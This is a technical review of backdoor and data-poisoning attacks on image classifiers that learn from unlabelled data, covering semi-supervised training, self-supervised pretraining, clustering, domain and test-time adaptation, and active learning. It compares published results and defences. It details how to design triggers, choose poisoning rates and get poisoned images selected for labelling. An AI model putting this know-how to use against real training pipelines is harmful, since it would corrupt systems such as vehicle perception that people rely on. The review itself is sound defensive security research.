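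Developers can also express uncertainty with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible classes rather than relying on a single probability. It guarantees that the set contains the true class at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time, and uses separate calibration data to determine how large the sets should be. In *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, Scholten and Günnemann (2024) point out that an attacker who manipulates the training and calibration data can change the sets significantly and make the guarantee unreliable. They propose a version with provable guarantees that limits the influence of each poisoned sample by combining classifiers trained on separate parts of the data.

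## How a trigger is learned when the attacker controls no labels

Carlini's chain of blended images causes the model to mislabel one chosen photograph, but a backdoor has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Training therefore has to pair the trigger with the target class repeatedly, and an attacker who can only add unlabelled images cannot label them as that class.

In the clean-label attack that Shejwalkar and colleagues published in 2023, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that belong to the target class, and the model labels them correctly.

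### How correct labels teach a false rule

Suppose a developer trains FixMatch on CIFAR-10 and the target class is "horse". The attacker adds a faint grid of brighter pixels to 100 photographs of horses and slips them into the unlabelled data. Training then goes as follows:

1. The model learns from the small labelled set, which contains no grids, so it starts by learning what horses look like.
2. It recognises the horses in the poisoned images. Once its confidence reaches the threshold, FixMatch gives them the pseudo-label "horse", which is correct.
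3. The model then has to predict "horse" for strongly distorted copies of these images. The horses differ in colour, pose and background, and the distortions hide parts of them. The grid is the same every time, so it is the easier thing to learn.
4. The model comes to treat the grid as a sign of a horse. If the grid later appears on a photograph of a ship, the model outputs "horse".

This pseudo-label loop also spreads a false label along Carlini's chain, but here every label on the poisoned images is correct.

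The attack barely lowers accuracy on clean images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of horses, and 4,900 of them have no grid, so the model still has to learn to recognise ordinary horses. Across all the tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the attack lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 91.1% to 93.5%. They suggest the grid gives the model an extra clue about the target class.

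As FixMatch assigned the pseudo-label "horse" to more of the poisoned images during training, the attack success rate rose. ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch, at first assigned "horse" to the poisoned images with low confidence, and the attack success rate against it climbed only after that confidence had grown. Both patterns fit the explanation that the model must recognise the horses before it can learn the grid.

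### Why earlier attacks failed

Shejwalkar and colleagues arrived at this design by testing existing attacks and working out why they failed. They poisoned 100 images, or 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and Shejwalkar and colleagues reported these attack success rates, in per cent:

| Attack | FixMatch | FlexMatch | UDA | MixMatch | ReMixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeHiB, with the developer's labelled data | 35.8 | 16.9 | 21.2 | 22.0 | 10.9 |
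| DeHiB, without it | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Clean-label BadNets | 10.2 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| Label-consistent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Narcissus | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

A figure around 1% means the attack had no effect, because a model with 91% accuracy that spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes would put 1% of images into the target class anyway.

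DeHiB (Yan et al., 2021) is an attack on semi-supervised learning. The attacker takes images from several classes and adds an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels calculated to make the developer's model label every image as the target class. The attacker then adds the trigger. To calculate the perturbation, the attacker has to train a similar model. DeHiB reached 35.8% against FixMatch when the attacker trained that model on the developer's own labelled images, but 0.9% with an equally large random sample from CIFAR-10.

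Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr, in *Supplementary material for The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, trace this failure to the fragility of the perturbations. In their example, an aeroplane, a car and a bird were all meant to be labelled "horse", but after random cropping the model labelled them "ship", "cat" and "cat", so the trigger appeared with different labels. If equal numbers of images from all ten classes carry the trigger and keep their true labels, 10% of the triggered images are horses, the same share as in the rest of the dataset. The trigger then carries no information about the class, so the model learns to ignore it. Their first lesson is therefore to poison only images from the target class.

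Feng and Li (2023), in *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web*, found the same thing with a different attack on FixMatch. Their attack succeeded 97.12% of the time when all the poisoned images came from the target class and 8.79% of the time when they came from different classes. They also point out that DeHiB assumes the developer trains on the labelled images before adding the unlabelled ones. Most recent methods use both from the start, so the results in the table show how DeHiB performs outside its original setting.

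The clean-label version of BadNets puts a few small bright squares on images of the target class. The model labels these images correctly, but random cropping and blanked-out patches remove the squares from many of the copies used in training. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that the trigger should cover the whole image.

Narcissus and the label-consistent attack also start from images of the target class, but they use adversarial perturbations. These work well when the poisoned images come with labels, but in semi-supervised learning, even mild perturbations made the model label a poisoned horse image as something else. The third lesson is that the trigger should be a repeating pattern that withstands noise, so that the model can still learn from any part that survives.

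Shejwalkar and colleagues also blame cropping for the failure of Narcissus, but their own supervised experiments suggest that the missing labels, which the model has to supply itself, matter more. With labels provided and strong augmentation applied, Narcissus still reached 99.5% attack success on CIFAR-10. The same augmentation cut the success of clean-label BadNets from 83.4% to 0%, so augmentation alone is enough to defeat its small-square trigger.

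The evidence that the pattern must repeat is weaker. Three other patterns that covered the whole image also failed, but Shejwalkar and colleagues describe two of them as somewhat repetitive.

### How often the attack worked

Shejwalkar and colleagues used the repeating grid to attack five methods on four datasets. They skipped two of the twenty combinations because training on CIFAR-100 took too long. A year later, Lee, Kao and colleagues repeated the attack on the same 18 combinations as a baseline for a defence (*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning*, 2024). Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent, first from the original experiment and then from the repeat.

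| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8 / 98.1 | 83.7 / 88.7 | 86.2 / 79.9 | 92.8 / 93.2 |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3 / 83.7 | 51.1 / 50.0 | 82.2 / 74.9 | 97.1 / 94.8 |
| UDA | 81.5 / 98.1 | 95.5 / 97.3 | 57.1 / 96.3 | not run |
| FixMatch | 88.1 / 97.5 | 97.1 / 98.8 | 92.4 / 99.6 | 91.8 / 99.2 |
| FlexMatch | 87.9 / 97.2 | 50.1 / 98.8 | 49.8 / 99.8 | not run |

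The poisoning rate was 0.2% of the whole training set, except in the original UDA test on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.1%. Four of the original paper's results fall between 49.8% and 57.1%, although the paper states at one point that every case was above 80%. Three of the four rose above 95% when Lee and colleagues repeated the tests. The low figures for FlexMatch and for UDA on STL-10 therefore probably came from details of the original training runs and do not show that these methods resist the attack.

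ReMixMatch on SVHN stayed near 50% both times. Shejwalkar and colleagues think ReMixMatch is harder to attack because it trains on mixtures of two images, which makes the trigger fainter. That can't be the whole explanation, because MixMatch mixes images too and was much easier to backdoor on SVHN.

The original figures for CIFAR-10 and SVHN are medians of five runs, but each CIFAR-100 figure comes from a single run. Lee and colleagues averaged three runs. The agreement between the two sets of results is therefore more convincing than any single result.

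The same poisoning rate can also mean very different shares of the target class. A rate of 0.2% means 100 images on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) points out that these images make up 2% of the target class on CIFAR-10 but 20% on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class. An attacker who targets a rare class can control much of what the model learns about it while poisoning well below 1% of the dataset. Road data also has rare classes, and a developer who tracks only the overall rate could miss such an attack.

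Attacks worked less well for some target classes than for others. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the model recognised clean images of two classes only 72% and 65% of the time, and attacks targeting these classes were less successful. This fits the explanation above, because the model has to recognise the poisoned images before it can learn the trigger. For two other classes, attack success was only around 65% even though the model recognised them well. Shejwalkar and colleagues suspect that these classes are so easy to learn that the model learns them without relying on the grid.

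### Images that create a backdoor and images that strengthen it

Connor and Emanuele (2022) worked on the same problem at about the same time in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*. They focused on the pseudo-labels that poisoned images receive and how an attacker could influence those labels by changing the images.

The attack targeted FixMatch on CIFAR-10, with 250 labelled images, and poisoned 500 images of the target class, or 1% of the training set. The trigger was a small pattern in each corner of the image. Before adding it, the attacker made the images harder to recognise, either with an adversarial perturbation that pushes the model away from the correct class but not towards any particular wrong one, or by blending each image with one from a different class.

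Without perturbation, the attack on FixMatch succeeded 73.7% of the time on average, compared with 32.9% for the same images in supervised training. With a moderate perturbation of at most 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, the averages were 93.6% and 82.6%. At 32 levels the attack on FixMatch failed, while the attack on supervised training kept improving. A horse perturbed until the model cannot recognise it loses the label "horse" under FixMatch but keeps it in supervised training, where the label is stored in the file.

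Blending gave the same pattern. Images with a 20% share of another class produced strong backdoors for some target classes and weak ones for others. A 40% share worked consistently, and a 60% share failed.

Connor and Emanuele attribute these results to a trade-off in how much the poisoned images are distorted. An unaltered horse reliably gets the right pseudo-label, but it is so easy to recognise that the model learns little from the trigger. Heavy distortion makes the trigger much more useful for classification, but the horse may then be labelled "dog" or "deer". If too many poisoned images get such labels, the trigger again appears with many classes and the model does not learn to use it.

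To test how much the labels matter, researchers ran the altered images through a fully trained classifier and counted how many it still assigned to the correct class. Perturbed and blended images with similar counts had similar attack success rates. The labels the model assigns therefore seem to matter more than how the attacker altered the images.

The backdoor also forms suddenly. In supervised training, the attack success rate grew gradually, but with FixMatch it stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. At that point the model confidently assigned nearly all the poisoned images to the target class, including some it had confidently assigned to other classes before. A likely reason is that once the model begins to associate the trigger with horses, the trigger makes it more likely to label the remaining confusing poisoned images "horse", and training on those labels strengthens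 the association.

Connor and Emanuele divide poisoned images into two kinds. Backdoor-creating images reliably get the target class as their pseudo-label and establish a weak link between the trigger and that class. Backdoor-strengthening images are confusing, so the model has to rely on the trigger to classify them.

They tested this division on the "automobile" class, which resisted weak versions of the attack. When 50 of the 500 poisoned images were heavily blended and the rest unaltered, the attack worked much better than with unaltered images alone. In another test, all 500 images started with a moderate perturbation. Strongly perturbing 25 of them helped slightly, but strongly perturbing 125 made the attack fail. A small change in the mix can ruin the attack, and Connor and Emanuele suggest defenders might exploit this.

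### Where the two accounts differ

In both attacks, the model labels most of the poisoned images with the target class, and the attack fails when the trigger appears with many labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues say every poisoned image should come from the target class and be unchanged except for the grid. But Connor and Emanuele find that a few images with uncertain or wrong labels help, and they include unaltered images from other classes among the possible strengthening images. The two views are compatible if Shejwalkar and colleagues' requirement applies to most of the poisoned images rather than all.

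The two studies also found different effects of adding more poison. Shejwalkar and colleagues' attack was most successful at intermediate rates, and they recommend poisoning 0.2% to 0.4% of the training set. Above that, they report, some poisoned images got other labels, so the trigger was no longer consistently paired with one label. Connor and Emanuele's attack failed below 0.6%, then improved and levelled off at higher rates, which they tested up to 5%. The two studies used different triggers and different image alterations, so the numbers needn't match. Training length may matter as well. Shejwalkar and colleagues stopped these FixMatch runs after 50,000 steps, half as many as Connor and Emanuele used. If a backdoor forms suddenly and late, a shorter run could end before it appears, and the attack would be recorded as a failure.

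The studies conflict most clearly on trigger size. Shejwalkar and colleagues say the trigger should span the image, but Connor and Emanuele succeeded with patterns in the corners. A single patch of 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of a CIFAR-10 image, reached 94.5%, while one of 4 by 4 pixels reached 1.4%. Connor and Emanuele used five times as many poisoned images and also made them harder to recognise, which could compensate for a smaller trigger.

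Feng and Li's results complicate this explanation. They also poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images with an 8 by 8 patch, using a related attack that makes the images harder to recognise, and reached only 23.45% against FixMatch. They used a different network, 4,000 labelled images instead of 250, and the target class "ship", one of the classes that had resisted Connor and Emanuele's weaker attacks. Any of these differences might explain the gap, and neither study isolates them. A patch can evidently be enough under some conditions, so a developer who looks only for patterns that cover the whole image could miss an attack.

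Feng and Li's attack also weakens the case for a repeating pattern. They trained a network to generate a faint pattern for each image, so that training on the poisoned image would change a model in much the same way as training on an ordinary image of the target class. This procedure doesn't require the pattern to repeat. With 500 poisoned images, the attack's success rate across six methods ranged from 87% to 97% on CIFAR-10 and from 29% to 80% on SVHN. The three lessons describe one attack that takes little effort and very few images, and they don't rule out others.

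Shejwalkar and colleagues also tried to adapt Carlini's chain, blending an ordinary image of the target class step by step into a copy with a strong trigger. The model assigned the target class to all the blends, but the backdoor stayed weak. They suspect the model learned little from the images with a faint trigger. Connor and Emanuele's blends instead weaken the picture of the horse and leave the trigger at full strength.

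### Newer methods and pretrained models

The attack also works on SemiReward, a newer method from 2024 that adds a reward model to semi-supervised learning. Using their own version of the repeating grid, Wang and colleagues measured attack success rates of 89.6% on CIFAR-10, 78.6% on SVHN, 68.7% on STL-10 and 96.3% on CIFAR-100.

They also tried a trigger that other researchers had developed for self-supervised learning. It alters the image's frequencies, meaning how quickly brightness and colour change across the picture, and is harder to see than the grid. Its success rate against FixMatch was between 84.6% and 91.5% on the four datasets. SemiReward, a newer method, was less vulnerable but still far from safe, with success rates between 47.2% and 74.9%.

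Most companies don't train a perception model from random weights each time, which may make this attack harder. Wang and colleagues poisoned 100 CIFAR-10 images and compared a model trained from scratch with one pretrained on clean images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The pretrained model was much less vulnerable, especially in the first 100,000 steps. They think a model that already recognises natural features relies less on the trigger.

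Connor and Emanuele found a much smaller benefit. They trained on the labelled images alone for 20,000 steps before adding the unlabelled ones, and the attack success rate fell only slightly. The labelled sets ranged from 250 to 40,000 images, so a shortage of labels can't fully explain this. Connor and Emanuele also made their poisoned images harder to recognise, which may have made the model's prior knowledge less useful. A clean pretrained model probably offers some protection, but a company that starts from its previous production model can't assume that model is clean.

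### Larger images and object detectors

All five of these backdoor studies, like Carlini's, tested only classifiers on small images, so their success rates may not hold for road scenes. Computing time is one reason for the small images. A single FixMatch run on CIFAR-100 took Shejwalkar and colleagues six days.

*Rethinking Pseudo Labels for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) describes a common way to train a detector on pseudo-labels. A teacher model learns from labelled images, then draws boxes, which serve as the pseudo-labels, around the objects it finds in unlabelled images. The developer discards boxes below a confidence threshold, and a student model that starts with the teacher's weights learns from the rest. As in FixMatch, the teacher sees a mildly altered image and the student sees a strongly altered one, with changed colours, blur and blanked-out patches.

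In principle the clean-label attack fits this procedure. If the teacher correctly draws a "cyclist" box around a cyclist who carries a trigger, the student could learn to associate the trigger with cyclists. Three differences would affect how well this works:

- A pattern over a whole street scene also covers the cars, pedestrians and signs in it. The student would see the trigger with many classes at once, which is the situation that made DeHiB fail. The attacker would have to keep the trigger on or near objects of the target class, where blanked-out patches can hide it.
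- A teacher that has learned only from clean labelled images doesn't change while the student trains. The growing backdoor therefore can't relabel confusing images, as it did in Connor and Emanuele's tests. This protection ends if the developer uses the student as the next teacher, or updates the teacher during training.
- A detector can also fail by missing an object. Teaching a model to output an extra "cyclist" is a different task from teaching it to overlook one, and the classifier results measure only the first kind of error.

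None of the five studies attacked such a detector, so these points are inferences from the procedure. The opposite conclusion, that pseudo-boxes are safer than pseudo-labels for whole images, is also an inference.

### What the attacker still has to know

Shejwalkar and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the classes and the semi-supervised learning (SSL) method, but not the network's architecture or the training data, and who has no images from the data's true distribution. They describe this attacker as having "no knowledge of target SSL pipeline", which is more extreme than their detailed assumptions.

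That last assumption seems to conflict with the attack, which starts with images of the target class. Such images are easy to get for common objects, because anyone can photograph stop signs or download pictures of horses. But in the experiments, the poisoned images came from the same distribution as the rest of the target class's data. An attacker's photographs would be taken with a different camera, in different places and weather. The model would still have to recognise them with high confidence, and the experiments don't measure how often it would.

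The published success rates also reflect some tuning. Shejwalkar and colleagues set the brightness of the grid separately for different datasets and methods, between 10 and 40 of 255 levels. Their recommended poisoning rate assumes the attacker knows roughly how large the dataset is. At 0.2%, a collection of 10 million images would need 20,000 poisoned ones, all of which would have to pass whatever selection the company applies. A real attacker would have to guess these settings, usually without seeing the result.

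Feng and Li also call their attacker "zero-knowledge", but this attacker needs to know the target class and the general distribution of the data. They tested whether a similar distribution would do by designing the trigger pattern on CIFAR-100, with images of the target class swapped in, instead of on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate fell only from 97.12% to 94.25%. Rough knowledge of the data therefore seems to be enough to design a pattern, at least when the datasets are as similar as these two.

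The attacker doesn't need to know which images the developer will label. When Feng and Li included some poisoned images in the labelled set with their correct labels, the attack success rate was still 96.89%. Human labellers who correctly mark each poisoned ship as a ship would not remove the backdoor. To do that, they would have to notice the pattern, which is very faint in this attack.

For cars, getting the trigger into the model's input after training may be the greater obstacle. An attacker can easily add a whole-image grid to a file before uploading it to a website, but adding one to a car's camera feed would require tampering with the lens or the image signal. A patch on an object is more practical, but in Connor and Emanuele's tests it had to cover about a sixteenth of the image. All five studies added their triggers digitally, with no changes in distance, viewing angle or lighting.

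## Other stages where unlabelled data enters: pretraining, adaptation and sample selection

In tests by Wang and colleagues, a model that started from clean pretraining was harder to backdoor than one trained from scratch. But pretraining data is often unlabelled too, and much of it comes from the web. Later, a developer may use unlabelled recordings to adapt the model to a new city or camera, or use the model to choose which recordings people should label next. An attacker can insert samples at all of these stages, though samples that work at one stage may be useless at another.

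### Pretraining on images without labels

Self-supervised learning produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. It uses no pseudo-labels that an attacker could exploit. The developer then trains a small classifier on these features, using a modest set of labelled images.

Contrastive learning is a widely used form of self-supervised learning. The developer makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the encoder to give both copies similar features. Some methods also train it to give different images dissimilar features. The encoder learns to rely on whatever survives the alterations, which is usually the main object in the image, such as a horse.

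A trigger can also survive augmentation. In 2023, Li, Pang and colleagues, in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, added a trigger to unlabelled images of the target class. The trigger was a faint change to each image's frequencies that covered the whole picture, so cropping didn't remove it. Both augmented copies of a poisoned horse image therefore contained the horse and the trigger.

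Li and colleagues use a simplified model to explain what happens next. They treat the features of a poisoned image as a mixture of the features of the clean image *x* and the trigger *r*:

> f(poisoned image) = (1 − α) f(x) + α f(r)

Training increases the similarity between the two copies, which is the product of their features. Writing x⁺ and r⁺ for the image and trigger in the second copy, the product has three parts:

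> (1 − α)² f(x)·f(x⁺) + α² f(r)·f(r⁺) + α(1 − α) [f(x)·f(r⁺) + f(r)·f(x⁺)]

The first part matches horse with horse, and the second matches trigger with trigger. The third matches horse with trigger, so increasing it makes their features more similar. If α is 0.3, the first two parts have weights of 0.49 and 0.09, and the two products in the third part have weights of 0.21 each, so 42% of the total weight links the trigger with the horse. The formula holds only approximately for real encoders.

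After pretraining, an image of a ship with the trigger has features close to those of a horse. The developer then trains the classifier on clean, correctly labelled images, and the classifier learns to associate such features with the label "horse". It will therefore label the triggered ship image "horse", even though the labelled data contained no triggered images.

An experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. As they strengthened the trigger, triggered images moved closer to the target class in the encoder's features, then moved away as the trigger drowned out everything else. The attack success rate also rose and then fell, with a slight delay. In supervised learning, it rose to about 100% and stayed there, because labels link the trigger directly to the class.

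In the main experiment, the attacker poisoned 1% of the unlabelled training data and knew nothing about the encoder or the later training. The table gives percentage attack success rates for three contrastive methods. ImageNet-100 is a set of photographs in 100 classes, reduced here to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 85.3 | 68.8 | 20.4 |
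| BYOL | 61.9 | 42.3 | 37.9 |
| SimSiam | 74.9 | 83.9 | 39.2 |

A failed attack would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two datasets. On those two, poisoning 1% of the data means poisoning about as many images as the target class contains. When only 0.1% of CIFAR-100 was poisoned, the attack against SimCLR succeeded just 12% of the time.

These results also depend on a trigger twice as strong at test time as in the poisoned images. The success rate of at least 99% in the paper's abstract required a trigger five times as strong. With equal strengths, Li and colleagues report success rates of 36% in one experiment and about 67% in another.

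Further training on labelled images did not remove the backdoor. The attack succeeded 86.3% of the time when the developer trained only the classifier, and 71.7% when the developer also retrained the whole encoder. With a weaker trigger at test time, the rates were 67.3% and 65.1%.

The damage can also carry over to a task with different classes. An encoder pretrained on poisoned CIFAR-100 images and then used for CIFAR-10 classified 55.7% of clean images correctly, but only 20.5% of triggered ones. The attacker has less control here because the target class may not exist in the new task. Triggered images tended to be classified as something similar to the original target, such as "bus" instead of "truck".

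Triggered images are hard to detect because their features are so close to those of the target class. A detector that looks for statistical oddities in the features caught 28% of triggered inputs, compared with at least 63% when Li and colleagues had planted the same trigger through supervised learning. Adding strong noise to the training images cut attack success to 16% but lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Weaker noise had little effect. A developer who doesn't know the trigger would have to guess how much noise to add.

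### Clustering without any labelled stage

Contrastive clustering uses no labels. It sorts images into a fixed number of groups while learning their features, and trains the model to put both copies of an image into the same group. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, argue that this strengthens a trigger twice, because images with the same trigger first get similar features and the grouping objective then keeps them together.

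In their experiments, they added a small coloured patch to some of the training images in each class, with a different patch for each class. At test time, they gave images the patch of another class. With 10% of the training images poisoned, accuracy on STL-10 was 76.5% for clean images and 10.4% for triggered ones, which is about chance level. The drop was smaller on ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, from 88.4% for clean images to 73.3% for triggered ones. The patches lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the poisoned training caused the larger drops.

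The attack disrupts the groups but does not reliably move images into one chosen class. Its poisoning rate was also 50 times the 0.2% that was enough against FixMatch. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker without labels, but their main experiments matched the patches to the images' true classes. The attack might do less damage without that match.

They also tried to repair the poisoned model by training it to imitate a clean one on a hand-screened 10% of the data. On ImageNet-10, this raised accuracy on triggered images from 73.3% to 85.8%, still short of the 88.4% on clean images. The repair requires a clean model, and a developer who already has a good one could use that instead.

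### Adapting to a new city or camera

A perception model often becomes less accurate in a new city, in different weather or with a different camera. Developers can adapt it using unlabelled data from the new setting, without reusing the original training data. This gives whoever supplies the new data an opportunity to poison the model.

Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data*, tested this on OfficeHome, a dataset of 65 kinds of everyday objects in four visual styles, including clip art and ordinary photographs. A model trained on one style correctly classified 59.0% of images in another. Adapting it with SHOT, which uses pseudo-labels, raised its accuracy to 70.4%.

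The attacker in this study supplies the unlabelled data but has no access to the model. As in the attack by Shejwalkar and colleagues, the trigger has to go on images of the target class, so the attacker first has to find them. Sheng and colleagues tried two ways:

- An attacker who has the true labels poisons every image of the target class and removes the labels before handing over the data.
- An attacker without labels asks CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with words, which images belong to the class. The attacker can then add other images to which CLIP gives a high probability for that class.

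They also tried two triggers, a cartoon picture blended into the image and an adversarial perturbation calculated on a separate model. With true labels, the average attack success rate against SHOT was 80.8% for the cartoon and 75.8% for the perturbation. Clean accuracy stayed above 70% in both cases, so a developer would still see the expected benefit from adaptation.

When CLIP chose the images, the perturbation succeeded even more often, 90.7% of the time. The extra images may explain this, because they add more poison and already look somewhat like the target class to a model. According to the paper's general description, the separate model used to design the perturbation was trained on labelled target images, so this test may still have relied on some true labels.

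The attacker could poison the entire target class, which made up about 2.5% of the unlabelled data. This fits a dishonest supplier much better than an outsider who adds a few images to a large collection. The attack was less successful at lower poisoning rates.

Sheng and colleagues also propose a defence, DiffAdapt, which works in four steps:

1. Adapt the model as usual, accepting that the result may contain a backdoor.
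2. Add random noise to each unlabelled image and measure how much the model's prediction changes. Poisoned images should change less, because both the object and the trigger point to the target class.
3. Average these changes over all images with the same pseudo-label.
4. Adapt the original model again, using each class's average as the weight for its images.

Suppose the average change is 0.02 for "bicycle" and 0.10 for "lamp". Each supposed bicycle then counts a fifth as much as each lamp in the second adaptation. The method also reduces the weight of clean bicycles, since it doesn't try to separate them from poisoned ones.

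The defence cut attack success from 90.7% to 7.1% against the perturbation with CLIP-selected images, and clean accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points. It cut success only from 80.8% to 69.6% against the blended cartoon. The weaker result matters more because a developer can't choose which trigger the attacker uses. DiffAdapt also doubles the computation required.

### Poisoning the labelled data instead

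Other adaptation methods train on the original labelled data and the new unlabelled data together. In *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) attacked the labelled data by adding wrongly labelled images from the new setting. The number of poisoned images was 10% of the size of the unlabelled dataset.

One test adapted a digit classifier from one collection of handwritten digits to another. The attacker labelled each poisoned image as the next digit up, so 1s were labelled as 2s. Training brought the new collection's 1s close to the old collection's 2s, and accuracy on the new collection fell from 92.17% to 0.97%. Mislabelled images from the old collection did no harm in this test, because the many correctly labelled ones outweighed them.

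Mehra and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the error in the new setting. In simplified form, it is

> error in the new setting ≥ label mismatch − error on the labelled data − feature gap

The label mismatch measures how much the correct answers for the same features differ between the two settings. The feature gap measures how different the two sets of features are overall. Training reduces the last two terms, but the developer cannot check the label mismatch without labels from the new setting. If the mismatch is 0.90 and the other two terms are 0.02 and 0.03, the error must be at least 0.85. When the mismatch is large, low values for the two terms the developer can measure therefore guarantee a high error.

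The attack was weaker on photographs of office objects, where the models started from clean pretraining, but most still lost at least 20 percentage points. This failure is much easier to notice than the backdoor Sheng and colleagues planted, because a few labelled test images from the new setting would reveal it and a reviewer could find the wrong labels. Neither check would necessarily catch a trigger on correctly identified objects.

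Mehra and colleagues also tested a clean-label attack with 1% poisoned data. The attack could make the adapted model confuse a 3 with an 8 in one chosen image, so it was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor. It worked better when the attacker started from images of the new setting.

### Models that adapt while deployed

Some models keep updating after release, using the inputs they receive. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) showed that poisoned inputs can do lasting damage to these models. After 20 poisoned samples, 100 ordinary ones restored accuracy only to 64.47%.

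A year later, Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that such studies assumed too powerful an attacker. A real attacker, they said, can rarely read a model's constantly changing weights, see other users' inputs or inject all the poison before adaptation starts. When they removed these advantages, they found the adaptation methods "more robust than previously believed", although their own attack still outperformed earlier ones.

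These attacks were mostly meant to make the model worse in general. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) instead describes an attack that makes the model misclassify only inputs with a trigger. The attack exploits the fact that many networks rescale each internal signal using its average and spread across a batch of inputs, so one person's images can affect the results for another's.

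Suppose a signal has the value 2.0 for a victim's image, with a batch average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.5. The rescaled value is (2.0 − 1.0)/0.5 = 2. If the attacker's images raise the average to 1.5 without changing the spread, the rescaled value falls to 1. Nguyen and Nguyen calculated small changes to the attacker's images so that such shifts would push triggered inputs towards the target class and leave other predictions mostly unchanged.

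The main test used batches of 200 images, half of them from the attacker. The attacker knew the model's original weights but not the adaptation method. On a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar distortions, a whole-image trigger succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, depending on the adaptation method. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, average success fell to about 60%. With shares mostly near 10%, it was about 38%.

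Averaging the model's weights over time reduced the attack's success rate to about 13%. The rate rose again to about 41% when the attacker also trained on blurred, cropped and flipped copies.

This attack doesn't need to leave a lasting backdoor, because it acts on triggered inputs in the same batch as the attacker's images. An online service that mixes many customers' images can produce such a batch. A car that adapts only to its own camera would be much harder to attack this way, because the attacker would have to control a large share of what the camera records, down to small changes in individual pixels. Sheng and colleagues expect online adaptation to be harder to backdoor than adaptation on a stored dataset, because it changes the model less.

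### Getting picked for human labelling

A developer who can't afford to label everything may use active learning. The model selects the samples it scores as most informative, people label them, and training continues on the enlarged labelled set. This looks like a safer use of unlabelled data because a person labels every sample that enters training.

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) exploited the model's choice of which samples to have labelled. They put triggers on images of the target class and made the model more likely to pick them. The human labels are correct, so this is a clean-label attack, and the labelling step adds the poisoned images to the training set.

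Active learning often picks the samples with the most uncertain predictions. One common measure of uncertainty is entropy:

> entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ

If a model assigns an image probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 across three classes, the entropy is about 0.15. For a second image with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. FixMatch would train on the first image and ignore the second, while entropy-based active learning would select the second for labelling and skip the first. An attack on active learning therefore needs images with uncertain predictions, whereas an attack on self-training needs most of its images to get confident ones.

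Zhi and colleagues first looked for target-class images that already had high entropy. They then tried many small changes to each, such as noise, blur and brightness shifts, and kept the triggered version that made the model least certain.

On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 0.5% of the unlabelled pool, and the model could pick 10% of the pool for labelling over ten rounds. Selection by entropy picked 29.1% of the poisoned images without the extra changes and 89.4% with them, and the attack success rate rose from 29.7% to 43.7%. The rate reached 48.2% with a related measure that picks the images whose top class has the lowest probability. With random selection, it was about 16%.

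Selection concentrates the poison. If 89.4% of the poisoned images end up in the selected tenth of the pool, about 4.5% of the newly labelled data is poisoned, nine times the share in the whole pool. A developer who measures the poisoning rate before selection would badly underestimate the rate in the newly labelled data.

The selection method matters too. When the model instead picked images with the smallest gap between the scores of its two most likely classes, it selected only 35.5% of the poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 30.0% of the time. One of the two triggers worked poorly on average, even with twice as much poison. The highest attack success rate across all the datasets and settings was 94%.

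The attacker must have the current model's weights and be able to change samples before they enter the pool. When Zhi and colleagues designed the images on one model and used them against another, selection and attack success fell to about the level of random selection, even when the two models differed only in their random starting weights. The experiment used the true labels instead of having people label the images, so it doesn't show whether an annotator would notice the trigger.

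### How the stages compare

The table compares one main result from each stage. The last column shows what remained after later training on clean data.

| Stage | What the attacker needs | Share poisoned | Result | After clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (Li and colleagues) | Images of the target class | 1% of the unlabelled training data | 85.3% attack success | 65–72% success after retraining the whole model |
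| Clustering (Zhou and colleagues) | Control of some images, matched to their classes in the main tests | 10% of the unlabelled training data | STL-10 accuracy of 76.5% clean, 10.4% triggered | Partial repair, tested on ImageNet-10 |
| Adaptation before release (Sheng and colleagues) | Control of the new data, with true labels in this test | About 2.5% of the unlabelled data | 80.8% attack success | Not reported |
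| Adaptation while deployed (Nguyen and Nguyen) | The original weights and a place in the victim's batch | 50% of each batch | 90–96% attack success | Not reported |
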